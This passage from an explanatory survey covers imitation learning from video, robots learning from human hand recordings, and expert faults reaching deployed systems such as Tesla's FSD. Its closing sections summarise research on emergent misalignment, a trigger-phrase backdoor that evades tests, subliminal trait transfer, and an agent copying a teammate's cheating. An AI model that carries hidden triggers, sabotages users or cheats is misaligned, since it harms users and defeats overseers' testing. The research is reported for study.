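2. Use the first network to give every transition in the video a code, and train a policy to predict the code from the current frame.
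3. Use a small set of labelled examples to train a decoder that turns codes into real actions.

The code has to be a bottleneck, too small to hold a whole picture. Otherwise, the first network might just pass on the later frame and learn nothing about actions. In a maze game where only the player's figure moves, four codes, one for each direction, are enough to predict the next frame. Training might happen to use code 3 for "left". A handful of labelled examples would reveal this, and the decoder could then translate every code 3 in thousands of hours of video.

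Morin and colleagues improved LAPO by swapping its last two steps. LAPO fits the decoder to the codes that its policy predicts from a single frame. Their version, LAPO+, fits the decoder to the codes that the first network infers from two frames, then trains a policy on the decoded actions. This makes better use of the labels for the same reason that labelling is easier than acting. LAPO+ consistently beat LAPO on the 16 video games.

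### When the background moves too

The second network's error is measured over the whole picture, and most real videos contain movement that has nothing to do with the agent. In a frame of 4,096 pixels, for example, steering might change 100 pixels and passing traffic 2,000, all by the same amount. If the code can record only one of these changes, recording the traffic reduces the squared error 20 times as much as recording the steering. The policy then learns to predict traffic, and no decoder can turn that into a steering command. The problem is even harder to notice if the background is correlated with the actions, as when pedestrians start walking whenever the driver stops.

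Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested this on four simulated robot tasks with 5,000 trajectories each. They placed the robots in front of moving video backgrounds, shook the camera and varied the robots' colours. LAPO did worse than cloning only the few labelled trajectories.

They then changed how the code was learned. Their version, LAOM, used frames up to ten steps apart, predicted a compressed summary of the next frame instead of its pixels, and had a code of 8,192 numbers instead of 128. A linear model could read the true actions from this code about eight times more accurately. The robots' performance doubled but was still only slightly better than cloning the labelled trajectories. The larger code had room for both the action and the background, and the policy had to learn to predict both.

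Using the labels earlier, while the code was being learned, raised performance 4.2-fold on average, to 44% of what cloning achieved with every action labelled. Nikulin and colleagues also required the code to predict the actions in the labelled trajectories they had set aside for the decoder, at most 2.5% of the data, so the change needed no additional labels. It also made small codes practical. Cutting the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered performance by 16% with the early labels, compared with 63% without them.

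The same approach handled unfamiliar backgrounds better than an ordinary labeller did. But when the labels came from one robot and the unlabelled video showed the other three, it did no better than cloning the labelled data alone. These figures are probably close to the best the methods can do, because the researchers used the true actions to choose the methods' settings, which a user with unlabelled video couldn't do.

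#### Telling the model where to look

Another remedy replaces most of the action labels with outlines of the agent. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called MaskLAM. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a general-purpose model for separating objects in pictures, finds the agent's outline in every later frame. Training then proceeds as in LAPO, except that prediction errors outside the outline don't count. Including the traffic in the code no longer reduces the error, so training doesn't encourage it. The networks still receive the whole picture, which matters when the agent touches something outside its outline.

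| Method | Extra information while learning the code | Simulated robots, return relative to the expert | Simulated robot arm, success relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 8% | 64% |
| MaskLAM | Outlines from SAM 2.1 | 36% | 83% |
| LAOM with early labels | 128,000 labelled actions | 57% | 78% |

Outlines close the gap to action labels on the robot arm and a little over half of it on the other robots, though Fechner and colleagues conclude more generally that outlines close the gap. The 57% here can't be compared with the earlier 44%, because these tests used only four background videos for the simulated robots, an easier setting than the 60 used by Nikulin and colleagues. The outlines don't have to be perfect. MaskLAM still recovered actions better than the other label-free methods tested when the researchers shrank or expanded the outlines by up to three pixels, and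 hiding up to 75% of the agent during training hardly increased its error.

An outline separates the agent from the background but doesn't separate the agent's movement from its appearance. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) reports that MaskLAM's representation changes even when only the agent's colour does, and that MaskLAM needs outlines during both training and use. A shaking camera adds to the difficulty because it moves the agent's pixels too. Nam and colleagues therefore describe each transition with several codes instead of one, so that camera movement and arm movement needn't share a code.

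Some latent action models seem to work without labels or outlines. *DreamX* (2026) builds on a video diffusion model and learns from recordings of human hands and robots. Adding action labels to its training made little difference. When the researchers replaced its codes with zeros, most of the movement in the generated video stopped while the scene stayed the same, so the codes evidently encoded movement.

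This conflicts with the results of Nikulin and colleagues only if both kinds of video are equally hard. Hands and grippers may cause most of the movement in manipulation demonstrations, whereas a distracting background can fill most of the frame in the simulated tests. Using a large pretrained video model does not by itself solve the problem. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* found that, on these simulated tests, changes in the features of one such model, V-JEPA 2, contained no linear information about the action.

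### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| BCO | Safe practice with the learner's own controls | Transitions that its practice never reaches |
| Labeller trained on human recordings | People using the same controls, for about 100 hours in Minecraft and 40,000 hours for FDM-1 | Actions with no visible effect, hidden settings such as mouse sensitivity, and unfamiliar programs |
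| Latent actions, labels only for the decoder | Video in which the agent causes most of the change | Actions that change less of the picture than the background does |
| Latent actions, labels from the start | Labels for a small share of the video, 2.5% in the main test | Robots that appear only in the labelled data |
| Latent actions with outlines | A segmentation model, a box around the agent and labels for the decoder | The agent's movement, when its colour or the camera also changes |

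The number of available labels matters as much as the kind of video. In the video games that Morin and colleagues tested, where distracting backgrounds were not the main problem, LAPO and LAPO+ often did far better than an ordinary labeller when there were few labels. They tended to do worse when labels were plentiful, so a code learned from video can hurt performance once there is enough data to learn the real actions directly. All five methods work best if the video shows the learner's own controls in use. For videos of people, researchers often use estimated hand positions in place of the missing actions, and a robot must then reproduce them with a different body.

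## What carries over from a human body to a robot?

Suppose a person wearing a head-mounted camera unscrews the cap of a bottle, and a robot has to learn the task from the video. The video shows human fingers from head height, while the robot will see its own hand from wherever its camera is mounted. Many robots have only a two-jaw gripper, which can't roll a cap between thumb and finger. The person may also move faster than the robot's motors allow. The person feels the cap loosen and adjusts their grip, but the camera doesn't record touch or force. Researchers call these differences in body, senses and controls the *embodiment gap*.

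A person unscrewing a cap uses no robot controls at all, so the video contains no robot actions for a labeller to infer.

### Turning a hand into a target

The usual substitute for the missing action is the movement of the person's hand. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, compute it in four steps:

1. Track the camera. A method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) works out how the person's head moved through the room.
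2. Estimate the hand pose. Another program estimates the position and orientation of 21 points on each hand, relative to the camera.
3. Compute the relative wrist motion. The first two steps together give the wrist's pose in the room. The program then expresses each pose relative to the one at the start of a short stretch of movement.
4. Retarget the fingers. An optimiser looks for the joint angles of a robot hand that best match the human hand's shape without exceeding the robot's joint limits.

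If C is the camera's pose in the room and H the wrist's pose relative to the camera, the third step is

Wₜ = Cₜ × Hₜ, ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ × Wₜ

For example, if the head moves 5 cm to the left while the hand stays still, the hand appears to move 5 cm to the right. Multiplying by C cancels this, so the wrist motion is zero. Multiplying by W₀⁻¹ removes the starting point, so reaching 10 cm forward gives the same target at a low table as at a high one. The robot's arm accepts these targets directly, and nobody has to match human elbows to robot ones.

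Papers call video processed in this way "action-labelled", but the labels are estimates of where the hand went and what shape it took. They are not recorded commands, and they contain no forces.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, tested such labels by replaying them in simulated copies of the original scenes. Retargeted motions completed the task in only 34.8% of 66 episodes. The robot's hand came close to the object but often failed to grasp it securely.

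The paper's own method, RoboTryOn, first turns the human video into a robot video. One model repaints the person's arm as a robot arm in selected frames, and another generates the movement between those frames. An inverse dynamics model trained on real robot recordings then infers the actions, which succeeded in 69.7% of episodes. The improvement comes partly from the robot recordings, which show how this particular robot hand grasps things. RoboTryOn still takes the wrist's position from human hand tracking, which is more accurate for that purpose.

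The researchers then trained policies on 50 converted videos for each of eleven tasks, plus 200 robot demonstrations covering four of those tasks. On the seven tasks without robot demonstrations, the average success rate rose from 3.1% to 73.0% on one robot and from 1.0% to 46.9% on another.

### EgoScale and the value of more video

Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, recorded in homes, shops, workshops and other places. Most of the hand tracking was noisy, but 829 hours came from a dataset with accurate tracking. The full recipe has three stages:

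- Pretraining on the human video.
- "Mid-training" on about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, covering the same 344 tabletop tasks. The people wore motion trackers and used the same camera arrangement as the robot, so the two kinds of recording match closely.
- Post-training on robot demonstrations of the task to be tested, usually 100 of them.

The robot had two arms and two hands with 22 movable joints each. Its five test tasks were rolling up a T-shirt, separating one card from a deck and sorting it by colour, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and transferring liquid with a syringe. The shirt task had only 20 robot demonstrations. For each method, the researchers trained two policies per task and gave each policy 10 trials, except on the bottle task, which had 16 trials according to the main text and 12 according to the appendix.

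To measure the effect of quantity, they skipped mid-training and varied the amount of human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71. These scores include partial credit (just picking up the tongs earns 0.4 on the fruit task), so 0.71 does not mean the robot succeeded 71% of the time.

The model's error in predicting hand movements in unseen human videos also fell steadily. The fitted line is

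L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

where L is the mean squared error and D the amount of video. The line fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9983, which means that it accounts for 99.83% of the variation in the error. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but then the error would be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. It then gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data removes about 0.002.

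The fit rests on only five amounts of data, and the line can't continue indefinitely because it would reach zero at about 3 million hours. Training sets are already approaching that size. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a later project called Dyna-2 trained on a million hours of human video and also reported steady improvement. *HumanScale* (2026) found a similar but looser relationship between 100 and 5,000 hours, with an R² of 0.86 on familiar tasks and 0.94 on new ones, but it measured errors after further training the models on robot data.

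#### What the four hours of robot data do

Human-video pretraining alone beat mid-training alone on most of the five tasks, and combining the two worked best. The full recipe improved the average success rate by 54% over a policy without pretraining.

The matched data mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. In a separate test, the model received one robot demonstration of each new task or object, along with 100 matched human ones. It succeeded 88% of the time at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing water bottles. Models trained without pretraining or without mid-training failed. The mid-training data contained neither task, though it included other folding.

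Four hours is a misleading figure for how much robot data EgoScale needs. The main tests also used up to 100 robot demonstrations per task, and the one-shot test relied on matched human recordings that ordinary video can't replace.

Some of what the model learned carried over to a very different robot, whose hands each have three fingers and seven joints. After mid-training that included this robot, the success rate on two tasks was more than 30 percentage points higher with human pretraining than without it.

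#### Do the fingers transfer too?

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of describing the human hand during pretraining. A model that learned only wrist motion did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Fingertip positions gave mixed results, because a small error in a fingertip could produce an implausible set of joint angles. Retargeted joint angles worked most consistently.

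*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting the robot's wrist position fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and robot. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not fall consistently, which is a reason for caution about how well finger motion carries over. The researchers tentatively attribute this result to the embodiment gap and to mistakes in the estimated hand motion. Success in simulation rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other, gains of only 13 and 14 successes in 240 trials.

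Both studies can be right, because finger labels may be much better than none even if adding more of them soon stops helping. EgoScale also used about ten times as much video, and its fitted line combines wrist and finger errors on human hands, so lower wrist error could account for much of the improvement.

### HumanEgo and the two-jaw gripper

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used no robot data and only 30 minutes of human video per task. Using robots with two-jaw grippers made the problem easier. The person's thumb and index finger serve as a virtual gripper. The midpoint between the fingertips gives its position, and the distance between them determines whether it is open or closed.

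Software paints the human arm out of each picture and draws a gripper in its place. The policy also receives 29 numbers for each hand and object, including the object's pose and the pose of both hands relative to it. A relative pose, such as a hand 5 cm above a cup, means the same thing for a person and a robot from any camera angle.

The method succeeded in 92.5% of trials, averaged over four tasks with 40 trials each. The robot had to put a croissant on a plate, restack three cups, water flowers and turn a crank. With 15 minutes of video per task, the average was 75%.

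The descriptions of hands and objects contributed more than the edited pictures. On the flower task, a policy trained on unedited human video alone succeeded 7.5% of the time. Training on pictures of the robot itself, which eliminates the difference in appearance, raised the success rate only to 32.5%. Adding the 29-number descriptions to the unedited human video instead raised it to 85%, and the full system reached 95%.

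A standard method called ACT, trained on 30 minutes of demonstrations by a remotely controlled robot, averaged 51.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that human video can be a better source of data, but this comparison changes both the learning method and the data. The system is precise only to about 1 cm, works less well without special glasses that track the hands in stereo, and can't yet handle tasks where an object moves within the hand.

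### When human video starts to help

In the Physical Intelligence study *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked how much robot experience a model needs before it can learn from people. They recorded 14 hours of human video showing situations missing from their robot data, then fine-tuned the company's π0.5 model on equal shares of this video and robot demonstrations of the most similar tasks.

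| Test | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's own summary, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), describes this as roughly a twofold improvement. That is true of the two tidying tasks, but the average over all four tasks rose from about 42% to 66%, or 1.6-fold.

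The researchers then repeated the experiment with models pretrained on less varied robot data. Human video did not help models with no robot pretraining or only a quarter of the usual variety, and on the dresser task it may have hurt a model pretrained with half the variety. It helped at higher levels of variety, and helped most when pretraining included other kinds of robots. Pretraining did not include the human videos. With more varied pretraining, the model's internal features for human and robot images also overlapped more. This may be why transfer improved, but the experiment shows only that overlap and transfer increased together.

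Kareer and colleagues could not reliably estimate how open a human hand was while it held something, so the model learned to control its gripper from robot data alone. In the egg task, the robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, and it learned which carton to use from the human video.

Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, in *EgoVerse*, also found that human video needs something to connect it to the robot. They tested three robots in several laboratories. Eight hours of varied human video helped little by itself, and human recordings made in the robot's own setting also helped little by themselves. But when the training data included two hours of these matched recordings, performance improved as the researchers added varied video. Human data improved performance by up to 30%, except that one robot became worse at bagging groceries. The researchers suspect that this robot's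 body forced its demonstrations to follow a different strategy from the human ones.

#### Why the scores are not a ranking

| Study | Hand | Human video | Robot data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, without mid-training | 22 joints | 20,000 hours of general activity | 20 or 100 demonstrations of each test task | 0.71 average completion, with partial credit |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-jaw gripper | 30 minutes of each test task | None | 92.5% full success |
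| Kareer and colleagues | Gripper | 3 to 5 hours of each new situation | Varied pretraining and demonstrations of similar tasks | 50% to 78%, some with partial credit |

The 92.5% and 0.71 measure different things on different tasks. Serving a croissant only requires getting it onto the plate, while using a syringe requires the same hand to aim the needle and work the plunger. HumanEgo represents the hand only as "open" or "closed", which is enough for the croissant but leaves out separate finger movements. EgoScale includes those movements but requires far more data. HumanEgo's training videos also showed the test task, while most of EgoScale's showed people doing other things.

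### Motions the robot can't make

Even when a person's hand is tracked perfectly, the robot may be unable to copy its motion. Suppose a person moves a cup 60 cm in one second, and the robot's top speed is 30 cm per second. The robot can follow the whole path in two seconds, or it can keep to the person's timing and stop halfway. It should take longer when clearing a table, but moving at half speed would ruin a pancake toss. The recorded states alone don't determine whether the path or the timing matters more, so the learner needs some other basis for choosing which to give up.

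Slowing human videos to the robot's usual speed often helps. The people in the RoboTryOn videos moved about 1.25 times as fast as the remotely controlled robot in the other demonstrations. Slowing the converted videos to match the robot raised success on the four familiar tasks from 75.9% to 85.7%, but changed it little on the seven new ones (73.0% to 70.4%). At twice the robot's usual speed, success fell to 57.1% on the familiar tasks and 42.9% on the new ones.

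#### Helping people demonstrate feasible motions

Another option is to give less weight to demonstrations that the robot can't follow. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) adds this weighting to BCO, which infers missing actions from the robot's own practice. In the resulting method, FABCO, the robot first follows random paths to collect data for an inverse dynamics model and a forward model.

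For each demonstrated step, the inverse model infers an action and the forward model predicts the resulting pose. If the person moved too fast, the predicted pose doesn't match the demonstrated one. The step's feasibility is the average of

exp(−|predicted − demonstrated| / σ)

over three coordinates of position and three of orientation, where σ sets how strict the score is. A perfect match scores 1, and a mismatch of σ in every coordinate scores 0.37. The learner ignores steps that score below 0.7, and discards a whole demonstration if it contains ten such steps in a row.

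The demonstrators, who hold a device shaped like the robot's gripper, also receive this score. A screen shows the infeasible parts of the path after each attempt, and the handle vibrates during the motion when feasibility drops. Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks, inserting a peg without hitting an obstacle and tracing a circle five times. Everyone first demonstrated without feedback, then in groups of five, each with one form of feedback.

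| Feedback to the demonstrator | Peg | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| None, with plain BCO | 0% | 26.7% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Screen | 78% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from people changing how they moved. With all the demonstrations recorded under both kinds of feedback, removing the weights lowered success only from 90% to 88% on the peg task and made no difference on the circle task. With only the first half of those demonstrations, the weights raised success from 32% to 76% on the peg task and from 36% to 64% on the circle task. Weighting is therefore most useful when data are scarce or when demonstrators are still learning what the robot can do. Some of the improvement over the first round may also have come from practice, since nobody demonstrated with feedback first.

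#### Judging feasibility from the robot's experience

If nobody can record new demonstrations, the learner has to sort the existing ones. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, do this while the robot practises. Their method, EF-GAIfO, builds on GAIfO, which rewards a learner for state transitions that resemble the expert's. An extra network learns to compress and reconstruct the robot's own transitions. It reconstructs familiar kinds of motion well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error e on a demonstrated transition gives a weight

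w = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to between 0 and 1

where the two thresholds τ change during training to admit more of the demonstrations. The discriminator then maximises

average of w × log D(s,s′) over the demonstrations + average of log(1 − D(s,s′)) over the learner's runs

where D is its estimate that a transition came from the demonstrator. A transition with a weight of zero has no influence on what the discriminator treats as expert behaviour, so the learner gets no encouragement to copy it.

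In a simple test, a point had to move to a goal, and half the demonstrations exceeded its speed limit. The average weight of feasible transitions rose from 0.14 early in training to 0.92 by the end, while that of infeasible ones rose from 0.02 to 0.14. The method reached the goal in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for plain GAIfO.

In another test, a four-legged robot had to walk to an object and pick it up with a gripper. The 30 human demonstrations deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot would struggle to copy. After training in simulation, the real robot succeeded in 70% to 80% of trials, depending on where the object was. Plain GAIfO and another weighting method succeeded in 10% to 30%. Each figure comes from only 10 trials, but the difference was similar across far more trials in simulation.

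EF-GAIfO can give a useful movement a low weight, as if it were impossible, only because the robot has never tried it. The low weight then reduces the robot's incentive to try it. The weights also ignore obstacles and terrain, so a motion that is easy on an open floor may still get a high weight next to a wall.

Neither weighting method can help much if the robot can't follow any of the demonstrations, because both work by favouring the ones it can follow. The robot that became worse at bagging groceries may have had a similar problem. If its arms can't bag groceries the way people do, it needs demonstrations of another way, or a reward that lets it learn one by practice.

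## Which faults of the expert reach deployed systems, and what limits the harm?

Feasibility weights discard movements that a learner can't make. They don't remove most of an expert's faults, since a self-driving car can roll through a stop sign just as a human driver can. Which faults reach the finished system depends largely on what the recordings contain and omit.

### Habits, disasters and recoveries

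Learners copy common bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, and more data from the same drivers only makes the copy more exact.

Rare dangerous events cause trouble when they are missing from the expert recordings. Suppose a child runs into the road once in 10,000 runs. The chance that 10,000 independent recordings contain no such event is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Engineers would need about 30,000 recordings for a 95% chance of at least one example. Testing on another 10,000 recordings may not expose the gap, because there is about a 14% chance that both sets lack the event. A fleet that makes a million runs a day would encounter such an event about 100 times a day.

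Recoveries are missing from the demonstrations because the experts are careful. Engineers at the self-driving company Waymo explain in *Learning to Drive* that they didn't want their drivers to climb kerbs or nearly hit things to show a network how to get out of trouble. Recording enough ordinary driving will eventually capture a child running into the road, but it may never capture a recovery from the kerb if the drivers are careful.

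### Teaching recovery with invented mishaps

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, tried to supply the missing examples of recovery without endangering anyone. Their network took a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and other road users, and predicted the car's path over the next two seconds. They trained it on about 60 days of continuous driving. In simulation, pure imitation was enough for lane following, stop signs and red lights, but the car often hit vehicles parked at the roadside or got stuck behind them.

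They changed the training as follows:

1. Take a recorded stretch of driving. Shift the car's position near the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turn the car by up to 60 degrees.
2. Fit a smooth path from the original start, through the shifted point, to the original end. Discard paths that bend too sharply for a real car.
3. Train on these paths at a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network learns to return to its lane without learning to swerve out of it.
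4. Add penalties for predicted positions that overlap another road user or leave the road.

The collision penalty is the average, over all pixels of the drawing, of

B(x,y) × O(x,y)

where B is the predicted probability that the car will cover that pixel, and O is 1 if another road user occupies it and 0 otherwise. The recordings contain no real collisions, so this penalty falls almost to zero once the network predicts the recorded paths well. Some of the shifted paths do run into other cars or over kerbs, which keeps the penalty active throughout training.

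On those paths, however, the imitation loss pulls the network towards the collision while the penalty pulls it away. To weaken imitation, Bansal and colleagues tried halving the weight of the imitation loss and, separately, switching that loss off for a random half of the examples ("imitation dropout"). The table gives results from 20 simulated variations of each situation.

| Training | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a deviation |
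|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | Collides about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never |
| Shifted paths added | Collides about half the time | About half the time |
| Penalties added as well | Collides about half the time | About half the time |
| Penalties, with imitation at half weight | Collides about half the time | Always |
| Penalties, with imitation dropout | Collides 10% of the time | Always |

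Recovery examples helped with recovery but did little to help the car get around the parked car. Penalties also did little while imitation kept its full weight. Imitation dropout worked much better than halving the imitation weight, although both give imitation the same average influence. The remaining 10% isn't an absolute error rate, because in some variations the car started too fast for any driver to get around the parked car.

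On two occasions behind a slow car, the network trained with dropout swerved too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. The version with half-weight imitation did better in this situation.

Bansal and colleagues also compared predictions on 10,000 recorded examples. The pure imitation model predicted the experts' paths more accurately than the full system, although it clearly drove worse. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a simulator study, calls low error on held-out recordings necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. But the Waymo result suggests that, of two reasonably accurate models, the better driver need not have the lower error.

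Invented mishaps cover only the situations engineers think of. Moving the car half a metre, for example, doesn't create an example of a child in its path. Recorded road users also don't react when the learner does something new, which matters in a merge, where drivers respond to each other. ChauffeurNet drove a real minivan on a private test track, but Bansal and colleagues did not yet consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software.

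### Learned driving on public roads

Tesla's engineers designed its cars' rolling stops, although the behaviour looks like a habit copied from human drivers. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers the recall of 53,822 cars that could pass through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The owner had to enable the feature in a settings menu, and the software then checked six further conditions, including good visibility, no relevant moving cars or pedestrians nearby, and speed limits of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes and disabled the feature through a software update.

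Engineers cannot simply switch off a habit that a system has learned. When Elon Musk demonstrated a later version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, in 2023, he said that no line of code made the car stop at stop signs, InsideEVs reported. The system learned from videos of human drivers. If such a network learns to roll through junctions, engineers have to change its training or add a rule that overrides it. Teslarati reported that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy people who creep past stop signs.

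In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into traffic violations by FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among an estimated 2.9 million cars with the system. In most reports, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane.

Human drivers do these things too, but that doesn't establish that FSD learned them from humans. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. That cluster fits a misread signal or a map error at least as well as a habit copied from drivers across the country. Some cars stopped fully at the red light and then drove on, which could happen if the system mistook another lane's signal for its own.

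The car's logs could help to separate these explanations. If the system registered a green light, the fault lay in perception. If it registered red and planned to go anyway, the fault lay in the decision, and investigators could look for similar behaviour in the training videos. NHTSA asked Tesla for such records in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December, including what the system perceived, whether that conflicted with map data and what the car planned to do. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

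The latest evidence has the same limits. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's driverless Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three video links as evidence and no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars might be copying drivers who speed there or failing to recognise that the lower limit applies. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal records of fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. Redactions limit what the public can learn from these records, and a system can be on during a crash without having caused it.

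Tesla's *Article 39*, part of its case for European approval, states that the FSD network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla also asks permission for the car to exceed the detected speed limit where traffic does. In a sample of 708 occasions when the car was over the limit, it kept to or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of the high-speed cases. This shows that the car resembles the drivers around it, but not that their speed is safe. The speed adjustment may also be partly programmed rather than learned.

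The same document reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. A policy can copy some human faults and still crash less than people do, but Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't control for weather, time of day, congestion or the difficulty of the situation. The figures also measure FSD together with a human supervisor who can take over.

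### Falsehoods learned from human text

Language models are easier to study, because researchers can choose the training examples and observe the result. The best-known early evidence of copied faults comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, and people answered 94%. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of similar form but generally did worse on *TruthfulQA*, apparently because they imitated people's false beliefs more closely.

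Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly more truthful on this test than GPT-3.5 until further training on human feedback improved it greatly. The feedback included judgements of which answers were good, which imitation had not provided. The test also has a flaw. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option in its multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The test's creators responded with a corrected format. A high score on the old format is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating misconceptions.

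### Narrow bad examples with wide effects

Training a model on bad code can cause harm well beyond the bad code it should be expected to write. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice. Such answers made up about 20% of its responses to eight selected questions, and about 6% on a wider set fixed in advance. The original model gave almost none.

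The spread did not appear in a control experiment where the assistant's answers stayed the same but the user asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain it. The effect seems to depend on what kind of assistant would have written the answer, whether one helping a student or one secretly sabotaging a customer.

In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The model then behaved badly on other subjects only when the prompt included the phrase, so it would have passed a test that left the phrase out.

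The cloning loss covers only the recorded states, which here are requests for code, so the network has to generalise to questions on politics or medicine. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that an internal feature linked to toxic characters became more active in such models. Strengthening the feature produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

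Later work has also found that fine-tuning on narrow bad data can make a model broadly misaligned, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. Up to 40% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *The Devil in the Details*, Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine newer open models on the insecure code and found that 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before fine-tuning.

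### Traits that no reader can see

Unlike the insecure code, which was recognisably bad, training data can look harmless and still pass traits from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists. The fine-tuned copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

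Worse traits also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher was a model trained on insecure code, the researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. The sum a + b determines which numbers the model writes, and b alone determines how much it likes owls. Both parameters start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises its b to 1, which also raises a + b to 1. A student that starts from zero and learns to copy only the teacher's numbers, by gradient descent on the squared error, raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each. It therefore acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls from the numbers alone.

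Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for one small training step. Let Δ_T be the change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and J the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. To first order, a student with the same starting parameters that reduces its squared difference from the teacher's outputs moves by Δ_S = α × JᵀJΔ_T, where α is the step size. Then

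Δ_S · Δ_T = α × |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the subject of the outputs. The argument needs both models to start from the same parameters. In the experiments, traits generally failed to pass between models built on different base models.

The effect is also fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it largely to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. But developers often train a model on text from a closely related model, so the condition that the two share a starting point is often met.

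Subliminal learning works through training. Showing the student the same number lists in its prompt did not pass on the preference. But an agent can also copy behavior in context, for example by cheating after it sees a teammate cheat. This does not change the agent's parameters, so cleaning the training data would not remove the bad example from the prompt.

### Filters, penalties and interventions

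Tesla's main stated defence against bad habits is to train only on examples in which a human driver handled a situation well, as a Tesla engineer explains in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted by Greenspun (2023). The people who graded the videos were told to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Such a filter can remove reckless drivers, but it reflects the graders' standards. A passenger in a hurry might well give five stars to a driver who rolls through an empty junction. Filters that favour smooth driving may also discard the few recoveries in the data, and no filter can add situations missing from the data, such as the one with the child. The owl experiment is an even harder case for filtering, because no single list of numbers was objectionable. Weighting demonstrations instead of discarding them does not solve these problems.

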